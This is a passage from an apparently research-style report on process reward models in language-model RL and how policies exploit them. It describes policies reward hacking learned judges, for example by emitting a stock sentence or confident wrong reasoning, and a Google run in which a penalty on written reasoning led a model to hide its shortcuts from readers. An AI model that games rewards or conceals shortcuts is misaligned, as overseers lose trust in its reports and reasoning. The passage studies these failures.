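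The other correction, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), changes the step rewards only where they would alter which attempts are best. Let U be an attempt's total PRM reward from some point onward, and U* the highest such total among correct attempts from the same point, or zero if that is higher. With an outcome reward of 1, the correction is

$$F_2=\begin{cases}\min(0,\;1+U^*-U-\epsilon) & \text{if the attempt is wrong}\\[2pt] \max(0,\;U^*-U) & \text{if the attempt is correct}\end{cases}$$

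where ε is a very small number. Correct attempts with low PRM totals are raised to the highest total of any correct attempt, and wrong attempts are lowered until they fall just short of the correct ones.

If ADOPS were applied once, at the question, it would leave the plain failed attempt at 0.70 and the correct solution at 3.55, and cut the padded failure from 6.70 to just under 3.55. The correct solution would then score highest, but only barely. If these were the three attempts in a group, their average would be 2.60, and the padded failure would have an advantage of about +0.95, almost the same as the correct solution. Training would therefore make both more likely, even though the correct solution ranks first.

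Such corrections have hurt performance in video-game experiments. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested both methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. GRM did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus. The version that subtracted all the bonuses at the end never scored a point, because discounting made the final deduction very large. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a deduction made 1,000 steps later has to be about 23,000 times as large as the original bonus to cancel it. The language-model versions use no discount, so they avoid this problem.

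All the ADOPS variants did better than GRM, but only the one that started without the correction and phased it in during training significantly beat the uncorrected bonus. The agent seems to have needed the uncorrected bonus early on, at least in that game.

### An audit of fixed data

To check how often step rewards favour the wrong solutions, Forbes and colleagues (2026) used a dataset from *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) with about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. Each step is labelled 1 if it is acceptable and −1 if it is wrong. Forbes and colleagues added each solution's step labels to its outcome reward and found the highest total for each question. They counted a correct solution below that total as a false negative and a wrong solution that reached it as a false positive.

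| Step rewards | False negatives (% of all solutions) | False positives (% of all solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 44.8 | 3.2 |
| With Delta | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| With GRM | 0 | 0 |
| With ADOPS | 0 | 0 |

The original labels misranked 48% of the solutions by this standard. But a correct solution counts as a false negative even if the solution ranked above it is also correct and just has more steps. That shows an incentive to write longer solutions, which leads to padding, but the 48% doesn't mean that wrong answers outranked right ones in nearly half the cases. The false positives are more serious, and there were far fewer of them.

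Delta's 13.5% may also be less alarming than it looks. Under Gao's formula, the total is the first step's label plus the outcome reward, so a correct solution with a good first step gets 2 and a wrong one gets at most 1. If the audit used that formula unchanged, a wrong solution could rank first only when no correct solution to the question had a good first step. Most of these false positives would then come from questions that the model never solved, where Delta ranks some failures above others. That ranking could even help in training, since an outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

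The formulas for GRM and ADOPS guarantee their zeros in the audit. GRM makes every solution's step rewards add up to zero, and ADOPS moves each total to the correct side of the threshold. The audit only confirms that the corrections do this on real data.

It is also weak evidence of how a policy would behave in training. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote the solutions was never rewarded for its step scores, so training had not pushed it toward exploiting them. The scores are labels from a larger Llama model that was given the correct answer, whereas a PRM used in training has to judge new text without it. Zeng and colleagues estimate from a small manual check that about 75% of the solutions have correct labels.

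They also discarded every step after the first wrong one, which removes any padding after a mistake. With one step marked wrong, a failed solution can match the score of a fully sound correct one only if it has at least two more good steps. A policy that learned to pad would easily meet that condition, so the 3.2% probably understates the risk. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy with either correction, so it is unknown whether the corrected scores help a language model learn faster than the outcome reward alone.

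## Exploits that come from the predictor's misjudgements

Even when the reward is calculated so that filler earns nothing, a policy can still gain reward by writing text that the predictor scores too highly. Such text may be rare among ordinary solutions, but training makes it common because it reinforces whatever scores well.

The damage from a predictor's misjudgements depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a PRM gives a high score to every correct attempt and, by mistake, to 1% of the wrong ones. If the policy solves a question 40% of the time, the high-scoring attempts consist of the 40% that are correct and about 0.6% that are wrong. If it solves the question only 0.5% of the time, they consist of the 0.5% that are correct and about 1% that are wrong, so about two thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. An exploit is also likely to be easier to learn than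 a solution, because a phrase that raises the score may work on every question, whereas each question needs its own answer.

### Training on a PRM's score alone

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and rewarded each attempt with the last step's score. The other used the Qwen team's seven-billion-parameter PRM, which is designed to detect the first wrong step, and rewarded each attempt with its lowest step score. Neither run added up step scores, so there was no summing problem for repairs such as Clip and Delta to fix.

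With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Every answer had become the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no error, so the Qwen PRM didn't misjudge it. The mistake was to use a model that judges steps as a measure of success. A good predictor of success would score the sentence no higher than the question alone, so close to zero for this policy. Giving zero reward to attempts without a readable answer, as in the medical training run, would have blocked this exploit, but the policy might then have learned to write an empty sentence followed by a guess.

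Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the higher reward in the Skywork run came from style. They reworded the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, without changing the mathematics. If the reward reflected the content, rewording should have made little difference.

| Answers to AIME 2025 problems | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
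| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the trained policy's answers removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions lowers the score by only about 0.02, so the drop is probably not a general effect of rewording. However, the 0.02 figure comes from the larger Skywork PRM, and Tiwari and colleagues don't show the proper control, which would be to reword the untrained policy's answers.

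They call the other 57% of the gain the "content component", but most of it probably doesn't reflect better reasoning either, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. It may come from wrong mathematics that the PRM scores highly, or from habits of style that survived the rewording. The 43% therefore estimates how much of the gain depended on wording, and the share that came from exploiting the PRM is probably much larger.

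Tests on ordinary text barely revealed the style problem. Tiwari and colleagues edited solutions from ProcessBench and measured how the edits changed the scores given by the two seven-billion-parameter PRMs.

| Edit | Change in Qwen score | Change in Skywork score |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
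| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs nearly ignored changes of wording, as they should. But they lowered a solution's score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average when it answered a completely different question. The paper's text describes Skywork as the better of the two at detecting a swapped question, but these averages don't support that. In a separate gradient-based attack, adding 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score for flawed solutions to unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92, while the Qwen PRM was resistant.

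The Qwen PRM lowered its score by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched the question. For that model, Tiwari and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. Their training runs were also close to a worst case. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems in AIME 2024, which has only 30, and the runs used no outcome reward. With so few correct attempts to reinforce, the policy had almost no way to raise its score by solving problems correctly.

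Policies that could solve more of their training problems did better when trained on PRM scores alone. For a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with either conditional reward modeling or the Prefix Utility Model, without the answer check, worked better than training with the answer check. The attack study is therefore strong evidence against replacing the answer check with a PRM on problems too hard for the policy, but weaker evidence against PRMs in general.

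### PRIME: updating the reward model as the policy changes

An exploit keeps working for the rest of the run if the reward model never changes. When the reward model keeps training on the policy's latest attempts, each overrated wrong answer becomes an example that lowers the score of similar text. Most PRMs can't be retrained continually because every update would need new human labels or thousands of new rollouts.

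Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this cost with a method called PRIME. It uses *implicit process rewards*, an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ, and a fixed reference model, π_ref, serves as a point of comparison. The reward for token y_t is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

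where y_{<t} is the text before the token and β is 0.05. A token earns a positive reward if the reward model finds it more probable than the reference model does. If π_φ gives the correct equation in step 1 of the fraction problem twice its reference probability, that step earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.03. If it makes the slip in step 2 ten times less probable, the slip earns −0.12.

The only training labels are the final outcomes. The token rewards sum to a score r_φ(y) for the whole answer y, which the logistic function turns into a probability, and the cross-entropy loss compares that probability with the outcome. Reducing the loss requires raising the probability that π_φ assigns to tokens typical of correct answers and lowering it for tokens typical of wrong ones. The earlier paper found that adding step labels to this training brought no further improvement.

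At the start of a PRIME run, the policy, the reward model and the reference model are identical, so every token's reward is zero. At each training step, the policy writes four answers per question and a program checks them. The reward model scores each token in these answers and then learns from the same checked answers. The policy trains on both the token rewards and the outcome reward.

To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues trained an implicit PRM in advance on 500,000 extra answers from other models. They ran PRIME once with this PRM frozen and once with it learning during the run. The frozen PRM was good at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones at first, but its accuracy fell steadily. The updated PRM became more accurate, and its policy scored higher on the tests. The best policy came from the run whose reward model began as a plain copy with no advance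 training. Exploitation would explain the frozen PRM's decline, but so would ordinary predictor drift as the policy's writing changes. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, and updating the PRM addresses both.

The next table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after training a seven-billion-parameter policy for 240 steps. REINFORCE is a policy gradient method with no baseline, and RLOO uses the average reward of the other attempts as its baseline.

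| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

With RLOO, PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, although each step took 28% longer according to the reported timings. PRIME was also much faster than VinePPO, which estimates values from rollouts. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 96 steps took 1.2 hours with PRIME and 13.9 hours with VinePPO, for final accuracies of 18.8% and 18.4%. However, when Cui and colleagues started from a base model without any fine-tuning, progress stopped after about 50 steps, possibly because the answers had become too similar.

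It is less clear that the gain comes from rewarding individual tokens. In the REINFORCE version, each token's credit is the outcome reward plus all the token rewards from that point on, which equals

$$R + r_\phi(y) - \sum_{i<t} r_\phi(y_i)$$

The last term depends only on the text before token t, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. On average, the policy therefore learns to maximise R + r_φ(y), the outcome plus the reward model's score for the finished answer. Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, but the shaping guarantee requires the final score to be the same for every attempt. In PRIME, a wrong answer still gains from a high r_φ(y), so protection against this exploit has to come from the outcome reward and from updates to the reward model.

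They also tried using the running total only as a baseline, without adding r_φ(y). This version averaged 36.6%, compared with 37.8% for the full version. By the formula, the two differ only in the score for the finished answer, so the gap is puzzling, because Gao and colleagues gained nothing by adding a learned score of this kind to the outcome reward. One possible reason is that the running total is on the wrong scale to serve as a baseline by itself. Near the end of a correct answer it is close to r_φ(y), so subtracting it cancels some of the reward the answer earned, and adding r_φ(y) restores it.

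### Cooper: updates for a judge that sees the reference answer

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more dramatic comparison of frozen and updated reward models. Its reward model takes a finished answer and the reference answer and estimates whether they agree, which is an easier task than predicting success from a prefix. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was right 89.4% of the time on a standard test.

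When the judge was frozen, the training reward of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Cooper prevents this by training the judge alongside the policy. For each question, Cooper takes one attempt that a rule-based checker accepts as correct and has an assistant model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. The judge then learns to score the original above the altered copy.

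Cooper depends on a checker that is more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. In a test on 1,098 answers, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, so its positive examples are reliable. But 204 of the 738 it rejected were also correct, and it had often rejected them because of unusual formatting. The policy's rejected attempts are therefore poor negative examples, so Cooper creates its own.

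The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen judge | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated judge (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper reports an average of 38.9 for the frozen Qwen run, but the run's five scores average 29.2, so the collapse was worse than reported. Updating the judge prevented the collapse, but for each model it beat the plain checker, which Cooper needs anyway, by only half a point.

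The judge's accuracy on the standard test stayed near 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, almost the same as the frozen judge's 89.4%. Only one of the two was easy to exploit, so accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how well a reward model will resist exploitation during training.

Keeping the reward up to date also isn't enough unless it is tied to real outcomes. A policy's certainty about its own tokens is always current, since the policy produces it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared rewards based on this certainty with rewards based on real test results for programming problems. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, reached 15.4% by step 100 when the reward came from test results, but declined to 9.3% by step 200 when it came from one measure of certainty. The policies trained on certainty also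 learned to cut their outputs short.

### Rewarding the reasoning only when the answer is right

One can also leave the reward model as it is and limit when its score counts. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, a paper first released as *Posterior-GRPO*, do this for programming problems, where running a program on test cases shows whether it works. Their reward is

$$R_i = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{outcome}} + \mathbb{1}\left[R_{\text{outcome}}=1\right]\cdot R_{\text{process}}$$

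The first term is 1 if the answer has the required layout, and the second is 1 if the program passes every test. The process score is a reward model's rating of the reasoning, between 0 and 1. The factor in front of it is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, so the reasoning adds nothing to the reward when the program fails.

This reward model scores the quality of the reasoning rather than the chance of success. To train it, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write a chain of thought for each problem, then an improved version and a subtly flawed one. The reward model learned to give the better version in each pair a higher score. The gate would work just as well with a predictor of success.

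When the process score was simply added to every attempt's reward, it climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps, while performance on programming problems stagnated. With the strict gate, the process score rose slowly and stayed moderate, and performance kept improving. A softer gate, which multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, did better than plain addition but worse than the strict gate.

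Plain addition can't rank a wrong program above a correct one with the same layout, since a wrong program gets at most 2 and a correct one at least 2. Its failure probably comes from questions on which every attempt fails. On those questions, only the process score differs between attempts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences. Two failed attempts with scores of 0.20 and 0.22 would get advantages of −1 and +1. On hard questions the policy therefore trains on the reward model alone, much as in the AIME runs. With the gate, both attempts get an advantage of zero.

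The gate's drawback is that the process score no longer helps on questions where every attempt fails, whereas VPPO and P2S try to get a training signal from those failures. When every attempt is correct, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but the gated process score still lets the policy learn which attempts reasoned better. The magnification applies there too, so the reward model's mistakes still influence how the policy writes. The reward model makes many mistakes. On 219 pairs of chains of thought that two of the researchers had checked by hand, it scored the better one higher 62.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Such a weak reward model is usable because the gate prevents the policy from getting a higher score by sacrificing correctness.

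A seven-billion-parameter programming model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO with outcome and format rewards, and 58.5% with the gated process score. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with the gated score gave answers 23% shorter than those of the outcome-only model. Using the same reward model on mathematics, Fan and colleagues raised the average over three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. Most of this gain came from AIME 2024, where the difference was two problems out of 30. The score on the 500-problem MATH sample did not change. All the runs limited answers to about 4,000 tokens.

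### Correcting the score from inside the PRM

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a method meant to remove the misjudgement itself. It assumes that some features of a solution, such as a stock phrase or the length of a step, correlate with high scores in the PRM's training data without improving the reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the PRM gives a score of 0.973 to a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

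Their method looks for these features in the PRM's activations:

1. They train a *sparse autoencoder* on each layer of the PRM. This is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. They collect wrong steps that the PRM scored highly, and find features whose average activity on those steps differs clearly from their activity on all other steps.
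3. For a new step, they set the suspect features to each of several typical values in turn, rebuild the hidden state and let the PRM compute a score each time.
4. They average these scores, weighting each value by how often it occurs in the data.

In symbols, the corrected score is

$$\hat R(x) = \sum_z \Pr(z)\;\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid x,\, Z=z\right]$$

where x is the reasoning, Z is the suspect feature and Y is the PRM's score. Statisticians call this a *backdoor adjustment*. Because every solution gets the same mixture of values for Z, a solution can't raise its score by having more of that feature.

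Song and colleagues used the corrected scores to guide beam search with three policies and two PRMs. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, and accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of policy, PRM and benchmark. The corrections lowered the scores of overrated steps by only about 0.04 on average. A drop of that size can change which of several close candidates a search keeps, but the impossible step would still score about 0.93, down from 0.97.

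Nobody has shown that this would protect a training run, since Song and colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected scores. Their method finds features that mislead the PRM on existing text. The AIME experiment suggests that this isn't enough, because rewording hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions but removed a large part of the trained policy's gain. A policy under training could learn to exploit features that the autoencoder never flagged. One could repeat the search on the policy's new attempts, but people would have to label wrong steps by hand for step 2, which is the work that PRIME avoids.

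### DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on PRMs

The best-known argument against PRMs in training is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* recounts, the developers tried PRMs early in the project and abandoned them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline.

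Later methods largely avoid having to define steps. PRIME, for example, scores every token. Judging whether a step is correct remains hard, but a predictor of success doesn't have to make that judgement. Its training labels still require questions with checkable answers, so these methods are limited to much the same tasks as the outcome reward.

Later evidence mostly supports DeepSeek's claim about reward hacking when the reward model is frozen. Hong's policy fooled even a judge that was given the correct answer. But DeepSeek's "inevitably" is too strong, because some frozen PRMs improved a policy without a collapse in the published runs. ReCode and Cooper prevented the score inflation seen in their own comparison runs, and PRIME's updates kept its reward model from losing accuracy as the frozen one did. *BoT-GRPO* (October 2026) still combines step scores with an outcome reward, and on AIME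 problems it gives zero to every step after the first wrong one.

The predictor does need retraining, but with PRIME this adds only about a quarter to the time per step, much less than DeepSeek's objection suggests. DeepSeek's decision was still reasonable for a large run in January 2025, before any of these repairs had appeared. The repairs have also been tested only on a small scale. Cui and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, but their longest comparison with an outcome-only run lasted 800 steps, and the ReCode and Cooper policies had at most seven billion parameters. Hong's frozen judge worked well for more than 100 steps before the policy learned to fool it, so a defence that lasts a few hundred steps may still fail in a longer run.

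## What the reward does to the written reasoning

The exploits described so far mostly reduced accuracy. A step reward can also change the text without reducing accuracy, which matters to anyone who reads a chain of thought to learn how a model reached its answer. That reader needs the written steps to be explicit enough to check and to be the steps that led to the answer. A chain of thought can meet one of these requirements without the other. A policy that has memorized the answer to the fraction problem, 14, from its training data can still write a flawless derivation, even though it would have answered 14 without it. Another policy might depend on shorthand that nobody else can follow.

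Step rewards plausibly make reasoning easier to check. A predictor scores only what is written, so a policy earns more reward by stating an intermediate result that it might otherwise have skipped. This incentive is clearest when the reward comes from a separate prover, as in *Rewarding Progress*, because a step then earns reward for helping another model finish the problem. Uesato and colleagues found fewer reasoning errors when they used a reward model, which is tentative evidence for the same effect.

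A derivation that the policy made up after settling on its answer helps a prover just as much as one the policy used to reach that answer. An exact prediction of the policy's own success would give the made-up derivation no credit, because the policy succeeds with or without it. A real predictor probably raises its score as the derivation continues, and it may also respond to a confident style, as the AIME runs showed. So a step reward may well make the text clearer, but it doesn't test whether the policy used that text.

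### How directly each reward acts on the wording

Suppose after the correct equation in step 1, the policy writes "Substituting back confirms this" without substituting anything. The true success probability stays at 0.60, but the predictor's score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The table shows how much more reward this sentence receives on average than a neutral sentence in the same place. The step reward has weight c relative to the outcome reward.

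| How training uses the prediction | Extra credit for the empty sentence |
|---|---|
| Not at all (answer check only) | 0 |
| As a baseline, λ = 1 | 0 |
| As a baseline, λ = 0 | +0.15 |
| As a step reward, counting only the step's own change | +0.15c |
| As a step reward, counting later changes and the final score | +0.15c if the effect lasts to the end, otherwise 0 |
| As a step reward, counting later changes, with the final score set to zero | 0 |

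An answer check rewards wording only for its effect on the answer, so on average, training neither favours nor discourages a sentence that doesn't change the chance of success. The reasoning can still be dishonest. If a policy does better after convincing itself of something, it will learn to do so, and Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when it never evaluates the reasoning.

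A critic used as a baseline takes every word as input, but it adds its own training pressure on the wording only when λ is below 1. A step reward affects the wording directly. With the weight of 5 that *Rewarding Progress* used for its smaller policy, the empty sentence would earn +0.75 each time it appears. How training adds up the rewards matters as much as the fact that they come from the text, because the version in the last row is equivalent to a baseline.

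### Answer-only training is not a clean comparison

Training only on final answers can also produce reasoning that nobody can check and that isn't needed to reach the answer, so a policy trained this way is an imperfect baseline for measuring the harm step rewards do to the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) show this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

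*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) comes from cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\left(p_k,\,p_T\right)$$

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer when forced to answer after the first k of T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The likelihood rewards described earlier also force an early answer, but they use the reference answer, whereas CIR uses the model's own answer, right or wrong. A CIR near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

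*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether the reasoning is enough to reach an answer without the question. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with several steps missing.

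Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 40 puzzle tasks, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. If the reward had no consistent effect on the direction of change, one would expect roughly this many declines. However, the declines were not random across tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

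The reasoning seems to have decayed mainly where the model didn't need it. To check this, the model was trained again on the same tasks but had to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was about 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. Where at least one of the measures had ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. On a task of rotating and cropping a matrix, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. The policy that Cheng and colleagues trained on summed PRM scores also planned without calculating, so text of this kind isn't enough to show that a step reward is the cause.

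These models had at most seven billion parameters and no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, and many of the tasks could be solved without reasoning. A policy working on competition mathematics can't skip reasoning as easily, so its written reasoning may degrade less.

Two fixes worked. In one, Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both ended near zero. With the extra training, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also ended higher.

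The other repair, which is closer to a step reward, adds either SR or CIR to the outcome reward with a weight of 1. Each addition generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained in a stricter version that removes any paraphrase of the question. This is the best evidence here that rewarding properties of the text can make it easier to check without reducing accuracy.

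It doesn't carry over directly to correctness predictors, because CIR targets the property that a predictor ignores. CIR may also have its own exploit, because the model supplies the early answers. It could raise the score by committing to an answer early less often, without relying more on its reasoning steps.

### What the text reveals about a step's effect

Giving credit step by step from the text assumes that a reader can tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this is hard to tell. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model writes that it may have misread the set-up, and later that it may have misplaced a point. The two steps read almost alike. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about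 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues measured this change for every step by sampling 50 rollouts from each prefix, using small Qwen3 models and problems from six mathematics benchmarks. The change is an advantage as this report uses the term, except that success usually means reaching the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. They called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance of success by more than 0.1. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test set for the smallest model qualified.

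The researchers then asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text. Some models were judges with no special training, and others were predictors trained on the measured values. The paper calls these predictors critics, although they played no part in reinforcement learning. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are consequential as the model flags more steps. The ceiling on this score allows for noise in the rollouts.

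| | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained predictors | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

Flagging steps at random would score about 0.02. The best untrained judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored a ninth of the ceiling. Among the trained predictors, one with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, so making the predictor larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. Results were even worse when success meant a correct answer, the definition a step reward needs.

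The predictors' better score on wrong answers may overstate their ability, because the consequential step in a failed solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. In correct solutions, a reward based on these predictions would assign much of its credit according to how steps look. A policy trained on it could earn more reward by making ordinary steps look decisive, though Du and colleagues did not train one to test this.

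The test is also hard, because predictors must identify a few rare steps after training on no more than 150 problems. A predictor can fail it and still be useful on average. For instance, the GenAC critic often missed the best of several candidate segments but still did much better than chance.

A model can also need a step that has little measured effect. Suppose a model would correctly evaluate a long logical expression from any point in its reasoning. Working out one part doesn't change its chance of success, because it would have done that work anyway, but it still needs the result. CIR could detect such a step, since the model has to answer at once and can't redo the work. The two measures therefore capture different properties of the same text, and a low score on one of them isn't proof of unfaithful reasoning.

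Another of their experiments comes closer to showing text that explains an answer without producing it. They gave a small reasoning model 100 stories in which most readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and added a cue to the prompt suggesting the opposite. The model judged the narrator not to be in the wrong 95% of the time with the cue and 37% of the time without it. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. With the cue, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases no step had a detectable effect on the verdict.

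### Google's accidental penalty on shortcuts

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty changed what the model admitted, according to measurements in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

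Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty on the text probably caused the drop in mentions.

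If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in wording would then come largely from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. This calculation is rough because features that go with shortcuts are not a count of shortcuts.

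This small run, which was not part of any production model, penalised shortcuts and used no correctness predictor. It shows that training can remove an admission from the text and leave the behaviour in place. It can't show how often a step reward based on predicted success would do the same, because that reward falls only when the text makes a correct answer look less likely.

Whether an admission lowers that prediction depends on the labels. Suppose a policy writes that it will hard-code the output that a test expects. If the labels come from that test, the admission is a sign of success, so the labels don't train the predictor to lower its prediction. If people or a judge model label each step as sound or unsound, the admission will score badly, and the reward will discourage the policy from writing it, much as the reward did in Google's run.

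The reward could also discourage expressions of doubt. Solutions that mention a possible mistake probably fail more often than others, so a predictor trained on copied outcomes may lower its score at the words "I may have made an error". The policy could then learn to leave such words out, or to stop checking its work. Yet in Du's data, steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential in correct solutions. An exact predictor would reward the check that found the sign error, since it raised the chance of success by 42 percentage points.
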